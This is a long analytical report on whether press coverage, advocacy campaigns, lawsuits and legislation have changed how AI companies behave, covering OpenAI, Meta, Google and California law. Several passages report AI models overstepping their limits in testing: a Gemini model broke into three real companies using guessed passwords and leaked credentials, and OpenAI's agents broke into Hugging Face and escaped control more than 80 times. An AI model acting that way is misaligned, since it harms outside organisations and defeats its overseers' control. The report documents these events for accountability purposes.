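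The story led to no visible change in other parts of the rulebook. Reuters had flagged more passages to Meta, and the spokesman said the company had not revised them, but he did not say which they were. The rules also let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and falsely say that a living member of the British royal family had a disease, as long as it added a disclaimer. Meta had no comment on either example.

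Reuters' reputation can't explain why Meta gave way on one point and not on others, because the news agency, the company and the document were the same in each case. Meta may have expected far less trouble over the other points than over the one about children. It also refused to give Reuters the new version of the document, so the public couldn't check even that the deletions had been made.

### Google's three break-ins

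The *Wall Street Journal*'s September 2026 report on Google informed the public more than it changed Google's behavior. In May, a Gemini model had broken into three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The model was supposed to attack a fictional company without going online. But Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional company had the same name as a real one and that the test had an unintended internet connection. The model got into one company by guessing passwords and into the other two with login details it found in a public repository.

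Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities but decided not to tell the public, and confirmed the incidents only when the *Journal* asked, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google said that the model had stopped after identifying the companies as real and had done no damage. It also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them. This comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited researchers to test its systems.

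Judging by the timing, the *Journal* can take credit for Google's admission but not for the safer tests, because Irregular said it had fixed all the known problems weeks before the story.

The *Journal*'s questions are the best explanation for why Google disclosed, since it had kept quiet for about seven weeks while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced break-ins that happened during Irregular's tests. Google might still have disclosed without the *Journal*, because its rivals already had and because three Democratic members of the House gave it and four other developers until 2 October to supply a complete list of such incidents, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. But members of Congress can't force a company to answer a letter. In its reported statements, Google did not promise to tell the public sooner next time.

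### The people who talk to reporters

Vox and Reuters both needed internal documents, which outsiders seldom get unless somebody takes a risk. American law protects the reporter much better than the source. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in recording it. An employee who leaks a private company's documents can't rely on that ruling to keep their job.

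Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws didn't help them, because the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

California closed part of this gap with SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Developers may not punish employees for reporting a reasonable belief that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The law also covers reports that the developer has broken SB 53. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also let staff report such dangers anonymously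 inside the company and must give the person who made the report monthly updates.

The protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so a contractor or salesperson who found evidence of those risks would have to rely on older laws. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company with the power to investigate, but not to journalists. It would not have helped whoever gave Reuters the Meta document, even if that person had gone to the attorney general first, because a chatbot that flirts with an eight-year-old is harmful but not catastrophic as the law defines it.

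The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by covering contractors and former employees. It would also protect people who report that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November.

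Other proposals could replace the state rules. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to one sponsor's office, a House package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. Insiders would then depend on whatever protection Congress included.

Even a good whistleblower law is hard to use, because a company rarely says it fired someone for speaking up. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case and that her former coworkers will have noticed. SB 53 makes retaliation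 easier to prove for the people it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

### Reporting without a leak

Reporters can investigate AI without a source inside the company. *Holding the Power of Big Tech Accountable*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, summarises methods that about 100 journalists, editors and researchers compared at a conference in November 2025. When a public agency uses an algorithm, they suggest using freedom of information laws to request contracts and user manuals first, and technical files only later. With a private product, reporters can study what it produces or ask users to share their own data. Bloomberg's reporters collected records from Uber and Lyft drivers in New York and worked out, without seeing any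 code, how the apps were locking drivers out of work.

These methods suit products that many people use. They would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face break-in, or what Gemini did in May, because both happened in private tests. Freedom of information laws don't apply to private companies. For the most dangerous models, which a developer may test for months before release, reporters must rely on leaks, victims and whatever the company chooses to say.

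Developers can use that dependence to their advantage because they decide who gets an interview, who tries a new model early and whose calls they return before the deadline. A reporter who covers one company full time has a lot to lose by annoying it. The journalists at the conference also described legal threats, non-disclosure agreements and pressure on sources as common obstacles.

Because the subject is technical, the press makes mistakes even when the facts are public. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced their break-ins separately, and for months much of the press treated them as unrelated escapes. Constantin (2026) explains in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then confirmed that all four breaches belonged to the same issue. She argues that four companies losing control of four models would be evidence about the models, whereas one badly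 configured test is evidence about how the companies manage a supplier.

That is a fair correction, but although somebody else left the connection open, the model still guessed the passwords. Her publication, The Next Web, had traced three of the four companies' incidents to Irregular in August, so reporters could work out the link with enough effort.

Hype is a related problem. According to GIJN, reporters write too often about what is new in AI and too seldom about who holds power over it. Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered the industry since 2018, urged them to think of the leading companies as empires. Reporters who do so would be less likely to copy press releases, but they may also be slow to notice when a company has behaved well.

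### Who pays for the reporting

News publishers increasingly take money from the companies they investigate. By May 2025, several dozen had signed agreements to license their articles to OpenAI or revenue-sharing agreements with Perplexity, an AI search company, according to the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025). The Tow Center, a research group at Columbia University, interviewed 34 people in 2024, most of them from news organisations. One called the deals "a really scary moment for journalism", while another thought they could be free money.

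Publishers are in a poor position to refuse. AI search tools answer readers' questions without sending them to the article, and TollBit found that these tools produced 95.7% fewer clicks than ordinary Google searches. TollBit runs a marketplace where publishers sell to AI companies, so it stands to profit from publishers' alarm. But publishers have been let down by a technology company before. In 2021 Facebook pledged $1 billion to journalism over three years, and the following year it decided not to renew its licences for news.

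The three AI cases offer little evidence that publishers go easy on companies that pay them. Reuters signed a deal with Meta in October 2024 and exposed Meta's chatbot rules ten months later. The *Journal*'s owner, News Corp, has licensed its articles to OpenAI since May 2024, and the paper has kept publishing stories that OpenAI must have disliked. Vox's parent company signed with OpenAI twelve days after Piper's story. But these are large newsrooms with reputations to protect, and nobody can count the stories that nervous editors dropped. A small publisher that relied on one AI company for a fifth of its income might behave differently.

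Owners can be a problem too. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) points to the *Washington Post*, owned by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's largest shareholder. The newspaper ran unsigned editorials in favour of building data centres, often without clearly mentioning that Amazon is one of the world's biggest operators of them.

People who fear AI also fund journalism about it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, pays early-career reporters to spend several months covering AI in established newsrooms. Its fellows have worked at *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge, the *Los Angeles Times* and NBC News. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation that shares those concerns.

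In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter, and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups mentioned in the story, helped fund Tarbell. NBC then added a note about the connection, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that funders have no influence over what fellows write and newsrooms have complete control. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

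OpenAI was right about the note, because readers should know when an organisation in a story has helped to pay for it, and NBC should have told them from the start. But as Tani describes it, OpenAI complained about who had paid for the reporting, not about its accuracy. Tani also says that fellows have written favourable stories about AI and critical ones about Anthropic, which suggests that nobody is telling them what to write.

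Crosson's defence doesn't rule out funders influencing coverage without dictating stories. An editor who is offered a free AI reporter will probably publish more about AI than one who has to pay for the reporter. This is agenda-setting, even if the reporting is accurate. Industry money can have the same effect, and publishers should disclose both kinds of funding. Tani thinks editors should be wary of the fellowships. His publication, Semafor, briefly took on a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. When Tani asked a leading media ethics expert for an independent opinion, the expert declined, citing ties to one of the organisations involved.

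## Do campaigns, boycotts and lawsuits change what AI developers do?

Reporters can expose what a company is doing, but most soon have to move on to another story. Campaign groups can press for the same change for years and recruit customers, employees or courts to help. Their biggest campaign opposed OpenAI's attempt to free its business from the charity that controlled it. OpenAI dropped that plan, but Not For Private Gain (2026), one of the coalitions that fought it, still calls the compromise that replaced it a major loss for the public.

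### Why two states had power over OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and donors gave it money to develop AI that would benefit humanity. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control so it could also raise money from investors. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control and turn the company into a public benefit corporation. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes this as a business that must consider interests such as society and the environment as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit would receive shares and pay for charitable work in fields such as health and education.

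The owners of an ordinary company could have approved such a plan themselves, but nobody owns a charity. Its assets are held for a stated purpose, and its directors may not use them for anything else or sell them for less than they are worth. Because a charity has no shareholders to sue directors who break these rules, American states give that job to the attorney general, who acts for the public. OpenAI has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware, so the attorney general of either state could have asked a court to block the plan. Even a delay would have hurt OpenAI, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could reduce a promised investment if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025.

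### Who made OpenAI drop its first plan?

Two coalitions with different aims urged the attorneys general to use this power. In April 2025 the lawyers, academics and former OpenAI employees in Not For Private Gain asked them to stop the conversion and keep the nonprofit in charge. EyesOnOpenAI, which Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes as more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, was more concerned with OpenAI's charitable assets and wanted them to go to a charity independent of the company.

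OpenAI announced in May 2025, about two weeks after the first coalition's letter, that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The timing and the company's account are consistent with the campaign having worked.

But the attorneys general might have acted without the coalitions' pressure. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had been investigating for a year and a half by October 2025, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The investigation therefore began in about the spring of 2024, well before either coalition wrote to him, though Public Citizen had asked him that January to look into OpenAI's charitable status. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also suing to stop the conversion. The coalitions probably made it easier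 for two elected officials to confront a rich company by giving them legal arguments and public support. But OpenAI could have ignored the letters if the officials had not had the power to go to court.

The final deal of October 2025 gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the company, while Microsoft held 27%. The Foundation also holds special shares that let it alone appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them too. Fortune (2026) confuses ownership with control when it describes the nonprofit as having ceded 74% of control. The first coalition therefore got part of what it wanted. EyesOnOpenAI did not get an independent charity, and in May 2026 it asked Bonta to revisit the deal, citing new evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

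### The 20 concessions, a year later

Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, let the restructuring go ahead in return for 20 concessions. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed what the public could know about each. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, presumed it compliant on eight for lack of evidence to the contrary, and found it potentially noncompliant on three. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. These are the eight concessions that matter most for safety.

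| What OpenAI agreed to | The coalition's rating |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Compliant |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Potentially noncompliant |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant |
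| A majority of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant |
| The company keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Partially compliant |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Not yet due |
| The company reports publicly each year on progress towards its mission | Not yet due |

The other twelve include keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California, meeting the attorneys general regularly, and giving them 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission.

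The Safety and Security Committee has used the most important power on the list, which is to delay a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had delayed other models by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. He was under oath, and OpenAI did lose time, so these delays are better evidence of restraint than a promise would be.

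The delays are weaker evidence that the concessions worked, because Kolter did not say when they happened or which models they affected, and the committee existed before the deal. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes it as continuing "its current role". The attorneys general may have protected a power the committee was already using, which would still be useful if the original plan would have removed it.

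The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. His testimony is hard to reconcile with a deal that made the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety. The July break-in at Hugging Face was an obvious test of this oversight, but OpenAI has not said whether it told the committee about the earlier warnings.

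In September the OpenAI Foundation named Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, to its board and to the committee. The complaint that OpenAI had not appointed a second separate director is therefore out of date. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October, calls the appointment a last-minute move to do the bare minimum. "Last-minute" is unfair, because OpenAI had about six weeks left, but the review is right that the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

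Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021. A critic replying to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that ties to the company have led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic himself, to act with less integrity. That is a reason to watch what Christiano does, but disqualifying people for such ties would exclude many of those who know enough to ask the company difficult questions.

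OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". It also points to the nonprofit's money, and said in March 2026 that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas including curing diseases and AI resilience. The coalition noted that this was under 1% of the Foundation's stake, which was worth nearly $200 billion. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, which would be almost $10 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation falls under different rules.

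The annual report could settle some of these disputes. OpenAI had not published one when the coalition wrote, and the first was due around the deal's anniversary in late October. The coalition asked for the report to cover which decisions count as "safety and security", when the committee had intervened, what staff the committee had, and how the company informed it of accidents. The coalition also wanted to know whether the nonprofit would keep its powers after OpenAI sells shares to the public.

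The coalition's review also shows how a company can respond when a promise becomes enforceable. In its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger until it has suitable safeguards. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million each time it breaks this second policy. OpenAI left the commitment to stop out of it, and says there only that it "may" seek outside advice. The Preparedness Framework is still in force, and OpenAI did pause some work on its Astra model under it, but the company can break its commitment to stop without being fined.

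### The Pentagon agreement

Users and employees could not rely on charity law to challenge OpenAI's February 2026 deal with the US Department of Defense. OpenAI had quickly replaced Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Samaa TV, people started a "delete ChatGPT" campaign, and uninstalls of the app rose by 295% on 28 February.

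That figure came from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how people use apps. A 295% rise means that almost four times as many people in the US deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but the total number isn't clear from the percentage. If one user in 2,000 deleted the app on Friday, about one in 500 did so on Saturday. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, so the effect on OpenAI's revenue may have been small.

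ChatGPT users could easily switch to a competitor, and Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. About 100 OpenAI employees and 796 people from Google also signed an open letter urging their leaders to jointly resist the Pentagon's demands.

Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new terms. The agreement now barred anyone from intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens or nationals. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract change to use them. Altman's admission and the speed of the change make public pressure by far the best explanation, though they don't show whether users or staff worried him more.

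OpenAI kept the contract. The new clause doesn't protect foreigners, and the word "intentionally" leaves room to argue that a particular use was an accident. In a letter to Amnesty International in May, OpenAI (2026) said the agreement also ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. It had published only extracts of the contract, so outsiders had to rely partly on the company's description. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the deal in March even after the changes.

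The sociologist Brayden King studied American boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and found that they worked mainly by damaging a company's reputation through news coverage, not by reducing its sales. The Pentagon case fits this pattern, as does the decision by Greg Brockman and his wife to cancel a planned second donation of $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. According to Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, he told staff that the group had become a distraction and that people had come to see it, "rightly or wrongly", as opposed to safety. The super PAC did not have to return his first $25 million.

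### A ballot measure that OpenAI shelved

Californians can pass laws by popular vote, and OpenAI itself tried to pass one on children's use of chatbots, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It backed the measure with Common Sense Media, a children's charity that had earlier proposed its own.

Many other child-safety groups opposed the measure. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) objected that the protections were too narrow, that the measure would limit families' ability to sue, and that a company accused of harming children would be writing the rules. A weak measure could also have been difficult to strengthen later, because California's legislature usually can't amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it.

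Some child-safety advocates have also claimed that the coalition promoting OpenAI's plan asked for their support without disclosing the company's role. California requires ballot committees to report their large donors, so anyone who checked could have found OpenAI's funding. But a parents' group that gets an email from a children's coalition may not think to check who funds it, and the coalition should have told the groups it contacted.

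OpenAI decided in February 2026 not to go ahead with the measure. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, welcomed the decision in a joint statement with the youth-led group Encode AI. In March, EPIC and others were still asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully, which suggests that the company had stopped campaigning for it without formally withdrawing it.

The opponents may have caused this retreat, since a fight with bereaved parents would have been expensive and embarrassing. But companies sometimes propose a ballot measure to get better terms from legislators, then drop it once negotiations begin. Fairplay and Encode warned in the same statement that OpenAI might try to put similar terms into a bill. No OpenAI executive is known to have named the criticism as the reason, as one did in the Pentagon case, so the opponents' influence is much less certain here.

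### Scorecards

A transparency campaign can also work by ranking companies against each other. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. A company gets a point for publishing the information, whatever it reveals, so a company with a dangerous but well-documented model could score highly.

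The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, gave ten companies an average score of 37 out of 100. Seven months later, the second edition gave fourteen companies an average of 58. This time the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, which included new information on an average of 16.6 questions. These disclosures are enough to account for most of the 21-point rise, and they are good evidence that publicly asking companies for specific facts can get some of those facts published.

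By December 2025 the average had fallen back to about 40, across thirteen companies. This was partly because the researchers had revised the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But the added companies can't explain why Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31, though tougher questions may explain some of that drop. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their products. A company that expects copyright lawsuits has a strong reason to hide its training data, and losing a few points in a university ranking does it little harm.

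The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives letter grades instead. The institute collects evidence on subjects such as risk testing and plans for controlling more powerful systems, and outside experts grade each company. Between the index's first edition in December 2024 and its third a year later, Anthropic rose from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+ and Meta from F to D. In the third edition, no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people can't control.

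The better grades are weak evidence that the index changed what companies do. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI and chooses the graders, and it changed both the indicators and the panel between editions. Some of the improvement also had other causes. For example, the institute gave OpenAI credit for publishing its full whistleblowing policy, but noted that the company did so only after reporters exposed its exit agreements. A scorecard can help journalists, investors and job applicants compare companies, but it has an effect only if they care about the result.

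### Families in court

In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. The same day, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, and it introduced them at the end of September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager couldn't use ChatGPT, and receive a warning if the system detected signs of acute distress.

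The details of OpenAI's changes suggest that the lawsuit influenced them more than the scandal over Meta's chatbot rules, which broke the same month. The family alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son over months of conversation without his parents' knowledge, and OpenAI's changes dealt with long conversations and notifying parents.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them in November 2025. Thirteen months earlier, a mother in Florida had sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge refused to dismiss most of her case, which exposed the company to demands for internal documents and to a trial. But senators had also introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before Character.AI announced its decision.

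The number of cases has since grown. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. In October eight states sued OpenAI in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. All these cases concern harm that a product has allegedly caused, and none addresses the dangers of a model still in training.

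### Can a court stop the next model?

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new frontier models. The four are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their complaint relies heavily on company leaders' own warnings that AI could destroy civilisation. According to Common Dreams, their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, said it was illegal for a company to release products it knows are unsafe.

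California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge stop a business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The groups say that developing uncontrollable AI is such a practice because it creates a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safety.

The groups must first show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property themselves. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies. The court said that the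 costs of the lawsuit itself don't count. The four groups may get past this stage if they can show what they spent and why.

Winning would be much harder. In the best-known Californian precedent, ten cities and counties sued paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. A judge found a public nuisance, and the companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million. But the case took nineteen years, and the remedy was to pay for removing a danger that already existed in people's homes. A judge who halted frontier AI would be acting against a possible future disaster and taking a very large economic decision away from elected politicians.

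Two earlier lawsuits sought such a freeze, but neither stopped OpenAI from developing new models. A 2023 class action asked for a temporary halt until the company set up an independent council to approve uses of its products, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. A Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of his state until OpenAI showed it had proper safety measures. In Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he writes that the company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president.

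No judge had ordered anything when the four groups filed their suit. The suit would not affect chatbots already on sale, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide.

Four days later Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, using the same two legal theories. An attorney general doesn't have to show he lost money, so he avoids the nonprofits' first problem. He also has past incidents to rely on, because OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. And his request is more modest, because he wants the court to make OpenAI test its models safely, not to stop it from building them.

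The fines alone would not worry OpenAI much. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it could be far larger if the court counted every consumer whom OpenAI misled. But the state also wants any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and a court order would let a judge punish the company for repeating it.

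The suit also casts doubt on the 2025 deal. Bonta said then that the concessions he had obtained would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety, and he is now suing both the company and the Foundation that was supposed to oversee it. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. He is right that other developers' models have broken into outside systems, but OpenAI's agents carried out the largest known attack, and the state says the company has not answered its detailed questions. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

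On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research groups would work inside the company to examine its safeguards. The lawsuit can't have caused this, because Altman had promised it in September, when Anthropic made the same commitment. Competition between the two companies and months of scandal explain it better.

### How companies fight back

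Companies can make criticism expensive. In 2025 at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI said the company had served them with subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents. The nonprofits included the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped organise EyesOnOpenAI, and Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two groups whose staff later wrote the September 2026 review. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Musk, to find out who funded the groups and whether they had been in contact with him.

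OpenAI's Jason Kwon explained the subpoenas by saying that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Musk runs a rival AI company, so OpenAI was entitled to ask whether he was secretly funding a campaign against it. The Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, had taken money from Musk years earlier.

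But OpenAI asked for more than that. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand that included his private messages about SB 53, then a bill that Encode supported and that would apply to OpenAI. Those messages had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Encode said Musk did not fund it. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the demands did not seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk.

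Sending a subpoena costs a large company very little, but answering one can take a small charity weeks. The founder of the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog that also received one, said insurers then refused to cover the group. Encode and Legal Advocates kept criticising OpenAI despite the demands. Nobody knows how many groups decided to avoid the subject, because they are unlikely to announce it.

### What the campaigns had to work with

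| Case | Legal power | Easy exit for users | Support from staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | Strong, through the attorneys general | No | From former staff | The nonprofit kept control, with 20 concessions |
| Pentagon agreement | None | Yes | Yes | New limits on surveillance; the contract stayed |
| Ballot measure | None | No | None known | OpenAI shelved it, for disputed reasons |
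| Scorecards | None | No | None known | More disclosure, then less |
| Families' lawsuits | Strong | Partly | None known | Parental controls and limits for teenagers |
| Suit to halt new models | Untested | No | From some who resigned | None so far |

The campaigns with legal power won the most detailed changes, and the one in which users could easily leave won the fastest change. Scorecards relied almost entirely on publicity, and their gains were the easiest to reverse. However, these are only six cases, and most involve OpenAI. The cases with legal power also received a lot of news coverage, so their results can't be credited to the law alone.

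None of these campaigns is known to have stopped a developer from training a model. They changed who controls a company, the terms of a contract and how a chatbot treats teenagers. The Safety and Security Committee's two delays are the closest example of a changed decision about a frontier model, but the public doesn't know what caused them.

The restructuring would also be hard to repeat at Google, Meta or Anthropic, which did not start as charities and have no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Their staff can still put pressure on them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. No law or agreement with a state obliged Google to keep that promise, and in February 2025 it removed the promise from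 its published principles.

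## Can public pressure change what governments do about AI?

Google could drop its promise about weapons because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. A law is harder to drop, but campaigners usually can't pass one themselves. They have to persuade legislators, who also hear from the industry, and then get the bill past everyone who can block it. American campaigners have become fairly good at persuading legislators since 2024, but they have had to give up much of what they asked for to get bills signed.

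### How pressure reaches a legislator, and where it stops

A politician who expects to lose votes over an issue has a good reason to act on it. She can learn little about her own district from national polls, so she may pay close attention to calls, letters and visits from constituents. In a Michigan experiment published in 2015, the political scientists Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which state legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. The effect would probably be smaller for an AI bill, because companies are more likely to pay lobbyists to oppose it.

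Hearings let legislators question executives in front of reporters, which can produce facts and promises even when there is no bill to vote on. Broad coalitions also help, because a politician has less to fear from her own party when she joins a cause that both conservatives and progressives support.

Even so, a persuaded legislator has only one vote. A governor or president can veto a bill. The US Senate's 60-vote rule lets 41 senators block a bill supported by the other 59. In Britain the government decides what the House of Commons debates on most days, so a bill that most MPs like may never come to a vote. These obstacles favour a bill's opponents, who can stop it at any one of them.

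### California's first attempt

California's Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious American attempt to regulate frontier developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to give the state attorney general their safety plans and to be able to shut down the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

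Three campaign groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Many people in Silicon Valley resisted it, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Google and Meta also opposed it, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress. Before the final vote in August 2024, Wiener weakened the bill by removing a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster had happened. Anthropic, which had asked for changes like these, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

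The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That is a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but it is at least as good an argument for a law that covers more models as it is for no law.

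The effect of lobbying is as hard to establish as the effect of campaigning. Newsom vetoed the bill after months of industry opposition, and he had said earlier that month that he worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry. The companies therefore probably influenced him, though he may have agreed with them anyway. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of the votes in each house, but it had not overridden any governor in more than forty years.

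The campaign for SB 1047 still achieved something, even though Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The campaign's organisers said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. They had an interest in saying so, but Newsom's message also credited the bill with having "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers, and he asked a group of academics to advise him on what to do instead.

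### Ninety-nine to one

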